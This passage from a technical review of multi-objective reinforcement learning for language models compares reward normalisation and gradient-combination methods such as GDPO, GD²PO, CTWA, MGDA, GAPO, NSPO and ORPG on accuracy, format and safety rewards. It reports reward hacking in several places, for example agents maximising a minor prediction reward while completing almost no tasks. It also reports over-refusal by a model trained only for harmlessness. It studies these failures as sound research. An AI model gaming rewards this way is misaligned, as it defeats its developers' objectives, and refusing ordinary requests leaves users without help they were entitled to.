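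$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_k,A)=\frac{\sigma_k^2+\sum_{j\ne k}\operatorname{Cov}(r_k,r_j)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma}$$

When the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $k$ and the advantage is $\sigma_k/\sigma$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the summed reward. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so training mostly optimises the one that varies more. If each reward is normalised separately before summing, both correlations are 0.71.

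A binary reward that a response earns with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the responses earn it and close to zero when almost all do. As a model becomes safer, its safety reward therefore varies less and has less influence on GRPO's update wherever another reward still varies.

Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, the readability reward dominated, and readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters altogether, and one of its English sentences scored 0.99 for readability. With MO-GRPO, readability rose to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred the MO-GRPO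 model's translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the GRPO model's.

Separate normalisation also makes the scale of each reward irrelevant. Ichihara and colleagues count this as an advantage because developers no longer have to tune the scale. But it also means that multiplying a minor reward by 0.1 to keep it minor has no effect. The developer has to include that factor in the weight $w_k$, which is applied after normalisation.

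### GDPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. The table gives average accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark, accuracy on AIME problems, and the share of tests passed on CodeContests, all in percent.

| Task | Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
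| Mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| Code, two rewards | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 47.3 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| Code, three rewards | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

For tool calling, each model was trained five times with each method, for 100 steps per run, on rewards for correctness and format. Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 76.3% to 80.7% for the smaller model and from 81.6% to 82.2% for the larger one. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so some of GDPO's gain may come from putting them on the same scale. Giving the format reward more weight under GRPO might also have helped.

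They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation on the smaller model. During training, the correctness reward rose about as much as it did with GDPO, but the model never learned the format, and none of its benchmark responses had the right structure.

The mathematics runs had a 4,000-token length limit and lasted 500 steps. Every model ended below its original AIME accuracy, so GDPO mainly reduced the accuracy lost to the length limit. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. GDPO's models exceeded the length limit less often in every comparison.

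On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO. With GRPO, the longest responses in each batch also grew sharply. Liu and colleagues call this a partial training collapse and blame GRPO's inaccurate advantages, but a difference between two training curves late in a 500-step run can't establish the cause.

In the two-reward code runs, GDPO raised the pass rate on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. When a third reward was added for error-free code, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs crashed less often and fewer of its responses were too long.

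None of these experiments included a safety reward. They show that separate normalisation can balance correctness against format, length and bugs. Fixed checks can measure all of these almost perfectly, whereas a safety classifier makes more mistakes.

Normalising each reward separately may not keep training stable either. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on mathematics problems without using reference answers. One reward measured how many sampled answers agreed, and the other measured how confident the model was in its tokens. When they summed the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward. Separate normalisation fixed the imbalance, but the policy still degenerated around step 240. They had to add a penalty on changes to the 2% of tokens that contributed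 most to the loss of variety. With this penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept about 89% of its best score on grade-school mathematics at step 340, while the scores of models trained on a single reward fell to zero.

The method leaves out GDPO's batch-level step, which might have helped. Even so, normalisation can't correct the rewards themselves, so it wouldn't help when a model's answers are consistent and confident but wrong.

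### One unsafe response in sixteen

Suppose a policy answers a programming question 16 times. Half the programs are correct, and one of the correct ones leaks users' passwords. The accuracy advantage is about 0.97 for each correct program and −0.97 for each incorrect one. For safety, the mean reward is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the leaking program has an advantage of −3.75 and each safe one has 0.25. The table compares the combined advantages before the batch-level step, with both rewards weighted equally.

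| Response | Number | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe | 7 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Wrong and safe | 8 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Correct and unsafe | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |

GRPO discourages the leak no more than a wrong answer, whereas GDPO discourages it almost four times as strongly. A developer would want this if the label is right and the failure is serious. GDPO puts most of the safety reward's weight on the one response that failed. The reward's total weight over the group doesn't increase, since the squares of its 16 advantages add up to 15 whether one response is unsafe or eight are.

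If all 16 responses in a group are safe, every safety advantage is zero. When each response independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, this happens in 85% of groups, so most groups provide no safety signal. The accuracy reward still updates the policy on those groups, so the policy can shift toward riskier programs without a safety penalty until one of the sampled responses is unsafe.

The emphasis on rare failures becomes a problem when the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose 0.1% of responses are unsafe, and the classifier catches them all but also flags 1% of the safe ones. About ten of every eleven flagged responses are then harmless, and most of the large negative advantages go to acceptable answers. Random mistakes would mainly add noise, which averages out over many batches. But if the classifier tends to flag any mention of poison, for example, training will keep pushing the model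 away from harmless answers about household chemicals.

When a classifier outputs a continuous score, normalisation can exaggerate small differences between safe responses. Scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 give advantages of 0.87 and −0.87, the same as if the last two responses had failed completely. Turning the scores into labels with a threshold avoids this, except near the threshold. Adding a constant to the standard deviation also shrinks the advantages, to about 0.05 and −0.05 in this example if the constant is 0.1.

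None of the studies discussed here measured how errors in a safety classifier affect training when each reward is normalised separately. The closest evidence comes from a small reward unrelated to safety.

### When a small reward takes over

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as agents, mainly in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. Completing a task earned 10 points. The agent also received a reward for predicting what it would observe next, which could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1. Every run that kept this reward with GRPO's ordinary normalisation collapsed, except some that made no progress in an artificial environment. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks.

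The cause is the same cancellation that made the length weight ineffective in groups of wrong answers. When every attempt in a group fails, the prediction reward can supply most of the remaining variation, and normalisation scales it up to full size. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs finished with a success rate of 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level reached without the prediction reward.

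This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose model failed to learn the format when they removed the standard deviation. The same mechanism could explain both results. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies a small reward in groups where the responses tie on the larger one. That helps if the small reward is for a format the model needs to learn, but hurts if the model can maximise that reward without doing the task.

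GDPO offers partial protection because it applies the weight after normalising, so a reward with a weight of 0.1 still produces only a small advantage in a group where every attempt fails. But if nearly every group in the batch fails, the batch-level standard deviation shrinks, and dividing by it in the last step scales the small advantage back up. The runs that collapsed in Wang's work used ordinary GRPO, so they don't show how often this would happen with GDPO.

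### Discarding responses with conflicting rewards

GDPO still adds positive and negative advantages together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, a paper from Alibaba, argue that this cancellation wastes useful signals. Their method removes conflicting responses from the update. The strict version discards any response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. The softer version keeps a response only if enough of its signal survives the addition:

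$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_kA_{i,k}\right|}{\sum_k\left|w_kA_{i,k}\right|+\epsilon}>\tau$$

It then scales down the update for prompts that lost many responses.

Their experiments include the only direct comparison of GRPO and GDPO among these studies that used a safety-related reward. They trained two models with one reward model for usefulness and another for harmlessness, and these are the harmlessness scores on three sets of prompts:

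| Model | Prompts | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | HH-RLHF | 5.849 | 5.800 | 5.863 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.897 | 6.874 | 6.893 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Alpaca | 6.272 | 6.212 | 6.296 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HH-RLHF | 5.469 | 5.619 | 5.708 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.834 | 6.845 | 6.891 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alpaca | 5.647 | 5.944 | 6.129 |

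Compared with GRPO, GDPO made the Qwen model more harmless and the Llama model slightly less harmless, and it made both more useful. The same reward models provided the training rewards and the final scores, so the comparison can't reveal reward hacking. It also doesn't test reasoning. This is too little evidence to say that GDPO improves safety.

GDPO also does not reliably beat GRPO on tool calling in later comparisons. In the Alibaba experiments with rewards for correctness and length, averaged over five runs, GDPO was less accurate than GRPO on two of three models. With an added format reward, it was more accurate than GRPO on all three. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. GDPO scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than GRPO in three settings and 1.8 points lower in the fourth. With one evaluation of 597 questions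 per setting, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so these differences could easily be noise.

In the group of 16 programs, the leaking program has advantages of 0.97 for accuracy and −3.75 for safety, so the strict version of GD²PO's filter discards it. The softer version also discards it, because its ratio of 0.59 is below the threshold of 0.8 that the Alibaba team used for harmlessness. The filter would protect a correct program that the classifier had flagged by mistake, but it can't distinguish such a program from a real leak, so it would also remove the leak from the update.

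Xu and colleagues found other problems with the filter. Whether it discards a response depends on the other responses in the group. In groups of four, replacing the others changed the decision for 9% of responses with two rewards and 16% with three. About a quarter of the discarded responses matched the reference tool calls exactly.

Their alternative, GPDPO, keeps the filter but also compares responses in pairs. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. An extra loss term then raises the dominant response's probability relative to the other's. This term updates only the responses that the filter discarded. In the programming example, each correct and safe program dominates the leaking one, so training would discourage the leak again. GPDPO had the highest tool-calling accuracy in all four settings, beating GD²PO by 0.8 to 2.5 points,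 but Xu and colleagues did not test it with a safety reward.

### Separate advantages for separate passages

Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, keep the advantages separate instead of adding them when each reward concerns a different part of the response. Their models solve a mathematics problem and then state how confident they are. The accuracy advantage applies only to the solution tokens, and the advantage from a reward for well-calibrated confidence applies only to the tokens that follow.

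The later passage needs a different baseline because its reward depends on the solution before it. Suppose two responses each state 60% confidence, one after a correct solution and the other after a wrong one. If the reward is minus the squared error, they score −0.16 and −0.36. Comparing both with their average would favour the first confidence report, even though the reports are identical and only the solutions differ. Pavlenko and colleagues therefore compare confidence reports that follow correct solutions separately from those that follow wrong ones.

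This method was tested against RLCR, an existing method that combines accuracy and calibration in one reward. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the new method roughly halved the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on MATH500, from 0.059 to 0.030, while accuracy fell from 68.7% to 67.9%. On a 7-billion-parameter base model, its accuracy was about equal to RLCR's, but its calibration was worse on the harder AIME problems.

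Separating the passages also made training less sensitive to the choice of reward. When Pavlenko and colleagues put a different calibration reward into the single sum, the model often learned to report very low confidence and refuse to answer. The same reward worked normally with separate advantages. They centred the advantages but never divided by the standard deviation, so their runs are further evidence that training on several rewards can succeed without that division.

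A developer could use the same approach to apply a safety reward only to the final answer, so that rewarding a good refusal wouldn't directly reinforce dangerous reasoning before it. But the model's reasoning often determines whether it complies, and those tokens would receive no safety signal. The method also needs clear boundaries between passages and enough responses of each kind. If the baseline groups responses by whether their reasoning is safe, and only one response in sixteen has unsafe reasoning, that response is compared only with itself, so the advantage for its answer is zero however harmful the answer is.

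## Finding and correcting interference between objectives

Normalising each reward keeps one from dominating the others, but training can still raise the combined score while one of the objectives gets worse. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference and derive a formula that predicts which objectives a small update will improve. Developers can use this prediction to adjust the objectives' weights, or they can compute a separate gradient for each objective and correct the gradients before adding them.

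### The covariance law

Consider one small training step. Suppose the new policy $p^{+}$ maximises the combined score $s$ minus $1/\eta$ times its KL divergence from the current policy $p$, where $\eta$ is the step size. As in Cho and colleagues' formula for safety under reasoning-only training, the solution multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential factor, here $e^{\eta s}$, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a small $\eta$, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1+\eta s$, so the probability of a response changes by about $\eta\,p(y)$ times the gap between its score and the average score. Multiplying this change by the reward $r_m$ for objective $m$ and adding up over all responses gives

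$$\mathbb{E}_{p^{+}}[r_m]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[r_m]\approx\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{p}(r_m,s)$$

which Lu and Jiang then average over prompts. An objective improves if responses with higher combined scores also tend to score higher on that objective, and it gets worse if they tend to score lower. With a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one part from the objective's own variance and one from each of the other rewards:

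$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_m,s)=w_m\operatorname{Var}(r_m)+\sum_{j\neq m}w_j\operatorname{Cov}(r_m,r_j)$$

Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.10 and a covariance of −0.05 with safety. With weights of 0.5 each, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is $0.5\times0.10-0.5\times0.05=0.025$, so accuracy improves. With weights of 0.3 for accuracy and 0.7 for safety, the covariance is $0.3\times0.10-0.7\times0.05=-0.005$, so accuracy falls even though the model is still rewarded for it. If the weights sum to 1, accuracy improves only when its weight is above one third.

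If safety also has a variance of 0.10, it improves whenever its weight is above one third, so any accuracy weight between one third and two thirds improves both. Such a range exists for any two rewards unless they are perfectly negatively correlated. A developer therefore doesn't have to sacrifice one objective just because the covariance is negative, at least for a single step and for a policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately.

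### Why the sign can flip during training

The covariances depend on the policy's current responses, so they change during training. For example, with three equally weighted rewards, accuracy might have a covariance of −0.05 with each of the other two. When half of the answers are correct, accuracy has a variance of 0.25, and its covariance with the combined score is $(0.25-0.10)/3=0.05$. When 90% are correct, the variance is 0.09 and the covariance with the combined score is $(0.09-0.10)/3\approx-0.003$, so accuracy begins to fall even though its covariance with each of the other rewards hasn't changed.

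Those covariances can also change during training. Early on, the longest answers may be rambling and wrong, so a reward for brevity also improves accuracy. Once the model stops rambling, the shortest answers may be missing necessary steps, and the same reward can then reduce accuracy.

The damage can also start slowly. Lu and Jiang consider a policy with only two responses to a prompt, one good and one bad for some objective. If the combined score favours the bad response, every step adds the same amount to its log-odds. Suppose that amount is 0.1 and the bad response starts with a probability of 10%. Its probability rises by less than one percentage point in the first step, but reaches 50% after 22 steps and 90% after 44.

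The law is exact only in the limit of small steps. Lu and Jiang prove that if an objective would improve without clipping, it still improves with clipping, provided that clipping removes only a small part of the gradient.

### Seven methods on three small models

To see how common interference is, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on Math500. Fixed rules scored each response 0 or 1 for accuracy, for conciseness and for clarity. None of the rewards concerned safety.

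They tested seven existing methods. Linear weighting uses fixed weights, and dynamic weighting changes them during training. A Lagrangian method raises the weights on conciseness and clarity while those rewards are below a target. Tchebycheff scalarization scores a response by its largest weighted shortfall from the best rewards seen so far. GradNorm balances the sizes of the objectives' gradients. MGDA searches for an update direction that improves every objective, and PAMA adapts MGDA to language models.

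All seven methods had trouble on at least some models. With REINFORCE, accuracy fell quickly under GradNorm on one of the Qwen2.5 models as responses became concise and clear, and the same happened under linear and dynamic weighting on the other. In contrast, the Lagrangian method on the first model and PAMA on the second kept accuracy high but did little to improve conciseness or clarity. Strictly speaking, this is neglect rather than interference, since an objective that fails to improve hasn't necessarily got worse.

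The results with GRPO were similar, except that Tchebycheff scalarization kept accuracy fairly high, though it had collapsed under REINFORCE. Lu and Jiang present the results as training curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base avoided most of this and could improve on all three objectives under the same procedures. Lu and Jiang explain the difference through a constant, $\mu$, that describes the shape of a model's optimisation problem. When $\mu$ is positive, the gradient can be small only if the policy's combined score is already close to the best possible, so training can't stall far from that optimum. The constant is larger if the policy already gives the best response a high probability, if that response scores well, and if the gradients from different tokens reinforce each other.

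This explanation is untested, because Lu and Jiang don't measure $\mu$ in the three models. Under their formula, with responses of 1,024 tokens, the longest they allowed, and the most favourable values for everything else, $\mu$ is positive only if the policy already writes the single best response, word for word, at least about 6% of the time. The probability of writing a particular long solution rarely comes close to that. Lu and Jiang also point out that a positive $\mu$ wouldn't rule out interference, since the combined score can converge while one of its parts gets worse.

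### Adjusting the weights during training

Lu and Jiang's own method, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), uses the law as a warning signal. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Sample 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, score them on every objective, combine the scores with the current weights and update the policy as usual.
2. For each response, compute how strongly the update favoured it. This is its advantage times the probability ratio, averaged over its tokens, with clipped tokens counted as zero.
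3. For each objective, compute the covariance between this number and the reward within each group, then average over the batch.
4. Smooth the result by adding 10% of it to 90% of the previous smoothed value.
5. Find the shortfall from a target, which is 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the other two. If the covariance is above its target, the shortfall is zero.
6. Add 0.05 times the shortfall to the logarithm of that objective's weight.

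If accuracy has a smoothed covariance of 0.05, its shortfall is 0.10 and its weight grows by about 0.5%. A hundred such steps would raise the weight by 65%. Ordinary training already produces most of the numbers needed, so the extra computation is negligible.

CTWA gave the most balanced results of the methods compared. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it had the highest accuracy and competitive conciseness and clarity. On both Qwen2.5 models, the Lagrangian method was slightly more accurate after 500 steps of REINFORCE but worse on conciseness and clarity. However, CTWA's target for accuracy was almost twice its targets for the other two objectives, while linear weighting gave all three equal weight. Linear weighting with fixed weights that favoured accuracy might have come closer to CTWA's results.

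A covariance near zero can also mean either that training is about to damage an objective or that nearly every response already satisfies it. If 99% of responses are safe, most groups of 16 carry no safety signal, and the average covariance with GRPO's advantages can't exceed about 0.04. With a target of 0.08, the weight on safety would therefore keep rising even though nothing was wrong.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, had earlier proposed two ways of adjusting rewards during training. The simpler one keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the combined reward by a factor that depends on whether the latest policy has pushed the Pareto front outward. It measures progress by hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) covered by all the combinations of scores that the policies found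 so far match or beat.

Suppose the only earlier policy scored 0.60 on accuracy and 0.80 on clarity, an area of 0.48. A new policy scoring 0.70 and 0.75 adds a strip of $0.10\times0.75=0.075$. The factor is

$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta\text{HV})$$

where $\Delta\text{HV}$ is the added hypervolume, so the next batch's rewards are multiplied by 0.61. A policy that adds nothing gives a factor of 0.5.

Lu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with the same three objectives. The table shows accuracy and response length, both averaged over the policies on each run's Pareto front.

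| Algorithm | Weights favour | Fixed weights | Hypervolume-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Accuracy | 83.2%, 701 tokens | 85.0%, 619 tokens |
| GRPO | Neither | 83.2%, 687 tokens | 82.5%, 683 tokens |
| GRPO | Efficiency | 83.7%, 650 tokens | 84.0%, 731 tokens |
| REINFORCE | Accuracy | 78.9%, 837 tokens | 80.5%, 827 tokens |
| REINFORCE | Neither | 79.8%, 872 tokens | 78.8%, 837 tokens |
| REINFORCE | Efficiency | 77.8%, 676 tokens | 79.0%, 618 tokens |

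The GRPO rows are puzzling because GRPO's standard normalisation cancels any common factor, so this one should have almost no effect. If Lu and colleagues used that normalisation, the differences in the first three rows are mostly noise between runs, and the differences for REINFORCE are no larger. Under REINFORCE, the factor has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate.

The second method recalculates the weights from the gradient of each objective, without needing a developer's preferences. Lu and colleagues report that it beat three sets of fixed weights on Qwen3-8B. But dynamic weighting was among the methods that reduced accuracy in Lu and Jiang's later experiments, so its success seems to depend on the model.

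### Directions that improve every objective

Gradient methods use the same test as SAVeR². A small step improves objective $i$ if its dot product with that objective's gradient, $g_i$, is positive, and two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative. SAVeR² corrects only the safety gradient, to protect reasoning. When neither objective has priority, a developer can correct both gradients.

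Take $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$, whose dot product is −1. Their sum is $(0,1)$, which improves the second objective and leaves the first unchanged. Projection removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$\tilde g_1=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2=(1,0)+\tfrac12(-1,1)=(0.5,0.5)$$

In the same way, $\tilde g_2=(0,1)$. The new sum is $(0.5,1.5)$, and its dot products with the original gradients are 0.5 and 1, so both objectives improve.

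The Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) instead looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_i\alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2\qquad\text{with}\quad\alpha_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

If the shortest vector is zero, no small step can improve every objective. Otherwise, a small step along it improves all of them. Researchers usually treat objectives as losses to reduce, so they call this a common descent direction. In the example, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the shortest vector is $(0.2,0.4)$. Its dot product with each gradient is 0.2, so both objectives improve at the same rate.

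Equal rates are not always desirable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, point out that an objective that is already near its best holds back one that still has far to go. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$ before solving the same problem. When both objectives receive some weight, their improvements are then proportional to the lengths of their gradients raised to that power. For the gradients $(10,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the methods compare as follows:

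| Method | Direction of the update | Improvement, first : second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (10, 1) | 100 : 1 |
| MGDA | (0.1, 1) | 1 : 1 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | (1, 1) | 10 : 1 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | (10, 1) | 100 : 1 |

When the gradients are perpendicular, GAPO with $p=2$ moves in the same direction as their plain sum. GAPO also assumes that a long gradient is a sign that an objective needs more work, but a gradient can be long just because its reward uses a larger scale.

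Li and colleagues tested GAPO with PPO on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. These are the results on the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that also supplied the training prompts:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9 |
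| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2 |

The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. MGDA improved both scores considerably, and GAPO with $p=1$ mainly raised harmlessness further. Li and colleagues computed these scores with the same reward models they used in training, but GPT-4o provided a partial check on 129 ordinary requests and 83 dangerous ones. In GPT-4o's comparisons, GAPO with $p=1$ clearly beat GAPO with $p=2$, although their reward-model scores were about equal.

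In another experiment, they scaled the gradients to the same length and then applied a user's weights. This did better than weighting the rewards when the two weights were fairly balanced (0.4 and 0.6), but slightly worse when they were further apart (0.2 and 0.8).

Storing a full gradient for each objective takes a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues computed the weights from the last layer's gradients alone. As a result, the method can't detect conflicts in the other layers.

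### Protecting abilities without training on them

Both MGDA and projection need a gradient for every objective, but a developer who trains only on harmful requests has no gradient for mathematics. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents NSPO, which protects general abilities using a record of the model's internal activity.

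Each layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$. Before training, Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and programming through the model and collected the inputs to each layer in a matrix $K$. If a safety update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K=0$, the layer's outputs on those examples stay the same:

$$(W+\Delta)K=WK$$

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and general prompts activate only the first input, with a value of 1. A safety update of $(0.3,0.8)$ to the weights would change the output on those prompts by 0.3. NSPO projects the update to $(0,0.8)$, so the output on those prompts doesn't change. For a harmful request with inputs $(0.6,0.8)$, the projected update still changes the output by 0.64, while the original update would change it by 0.82.

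In a real model, general prompts activate almost every direction at least slightly. Niu and colleagues therefore compute the eigenvectors of $KK^{\top}$ and allow updates only along those with eigenvalues below 0.0005, so the protection is approximate. The argument also assumes plain gradient steps. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the update to each weight separately, which can move a projected update back into the protected directions.

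They trained two instruction-tuned models on 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with no general data, and used a safety classifier for the reward. The first three rows below give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Benchmark (%) | Llama3-8B, before | Llama3-8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
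| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| ALERT | 3.8 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| MATH accuracy | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

Mathematics and programming scores barely changed on either model. A competing method, W-DOOR, made Qwen2.5-7B about as safe on HarmBench but cut its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 81.7% to 57.9%. Another, BFPO, used both general and safety data and preserved general abilities, but 11.3% of HarmBench requests still succeeded against the Qwen model. The seven safety benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they don't measure over-refusal, but the small drop in Llama's AlpacaEval score suggests that it wasn't refusing many ordinary requests.

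NSPO has no KL penalty. In an ablation, GRPO without a penalty made the models safe but damaged their general abilities, while adding the penalty protected those abilities but left the models much less safe. The penalty's coefficient was 0.1, a hundred times what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1, so a weaker penalty might have given a better balance.

The projection adds little computation. NSPO finds the protected directions only once, and each training step then took 84.8 seconds on the Llama model and 102.3 seconds on the Qwen model. These steps were 5% and 8% longer than with GRPO without a KL penalty, but about a fifth shorter than with GRPO with the penalty, since the penalty requires a reference model. NSPO used about 3 gigabytes more memory than GRPO without the penalty.

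A trade-off between safety and general abilities remains, though it is easier to control. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, general abilities held up better but safety got worse, because fewer directions were left for the safety update. Long written reasoning might use still more directions, but the tests covered only ordinary instruction-tuned models, so it's unclear how many would be left in a reasoning model.

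### Interference when gradients rarely conflict

Lu and Jiang also measured the cosines between the gradients for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. In all three models, the cosines were mostly non-negative and approached zero as training continued. They conclude that objectives can interfere even when their gradients don't oppose each other, in which case projection would have little to correct.

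For a single small step, this can't be the whole story. If no two gradients have a negative dot product, any sum with positive weights improves every objective, because

$$g_m\cdot\sum_j w_jg_j\;\ge\;w_m\|g_m\|^2>0$$

Something must have happened that the average cosine doesn't capture. The occasional negative values may have mattered, or the steps may have been too large for this approximation. The gradients came from small batches and may have been noisy. The model may also have overfitted, since Lu and Jiang trained for up to 90 passes through the data and reported performance on separate test problems. An update can improve accuracy on the training problems and still reduce it on the test problems. Plotting training and test accuracy together would help separate these explanations.

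In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found that conflicts were rare. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for helpfulness and harmlessness, computed a separate gradient for each objective and compared several ways of combining the gradients. They recorded no conflicts in 100 steps when they added the gradients. They also recorded none with projection, so the two methods were effectively the same algorithm, and their scores differed by no more than the variation between runs.

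ORPG also changes the update when the gradients agree. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the lengths of the gradients, $u_1$ and $u_2$ their directions, $c$ the cosine of the angle between them and $S$ the length of their sum. ORPG mixes that sum with a version in which the longer gradient counts for less:

$$z=(1-\alpha)(g_1+g_2)+\alpha\,S\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},\qquad v=\sqrt{n_1}\,u_1+\sqrt{n_2}\,u_2,\qquad \alpha=0.25\,c$$

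It then rescales $z$ to the length $S$. When the gradients conflict, it uses projection. The results below are averages over three sets of prompts and three training runs.

| Method | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Separate gradients, projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| ORPG without projection | 5.563 | 6.859 |
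| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Most of the gain over the plain sum came from the rule for gradients that agree, which is surprising because that rule changes the update very little. If one gradient is four times as long as the other and the angle between them is 60 degrees, ORPG turns the update by about one degree. Such small corrections could add up over many steps, but the result needs independent replication.

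ORPG's scores also varied very little between training runs. On 512 Alpaca prompts, the standard deviation of average usefulness was 0.002. If repeated answers to the same prompt differed by only half a point in score, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.02. The trained policy may therefore be giving nearly identical answers each time it receives the same prompt, or its scores may be close to a ceiling. The evaluation used the same reward models as training, so ruling out reward hacking would require a separate judge.

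Fang and colleagues also trained the model to give correct and short mathematical answers. ORPG raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 66.7% and shortened responses from 3,165 to 2,554 tokens, while GRPO lowered accuracy to 60.7%. But simply adding the separate gradients reached 66.0%, with responses of 2,400 tokens. Unlike GRPO, the versions with separate gradients compared lengths only among correct answers, much like the gate that helped Liu and colleagues. This difference probably explains most of GRPO's lower accuracy.

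The mathematics run took 21.9 hours on eight H200 graphics processors, or about 175 GPU-hours for 100 steps. Fang and colleagues timed only ORPG, so we can't tell how much time the second gradient added. In general, computing a separate gradient for each objective requires an extra backward pass through the model, whereas CTWA uses only the rewards and advantages.

CTWA compares rewards for the same response, which takes less computation than comparing gradients. But it can't detect interference when mathematics problems have only an accuracy score and harmful requests have only a safety score. Developers would have to run the safety classifier on mathematics answers too, and nearly all of those would be safe. Gradients can still show a conflict between the two sets of prompts, and the ablation of SAVeR² suggests that correcting it may be worthwhile. Developers could record the dot products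 of the gradients during a short trial run to see whether conflicts occur often enough to justify the extra computation.

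## Setting safety as a constraint

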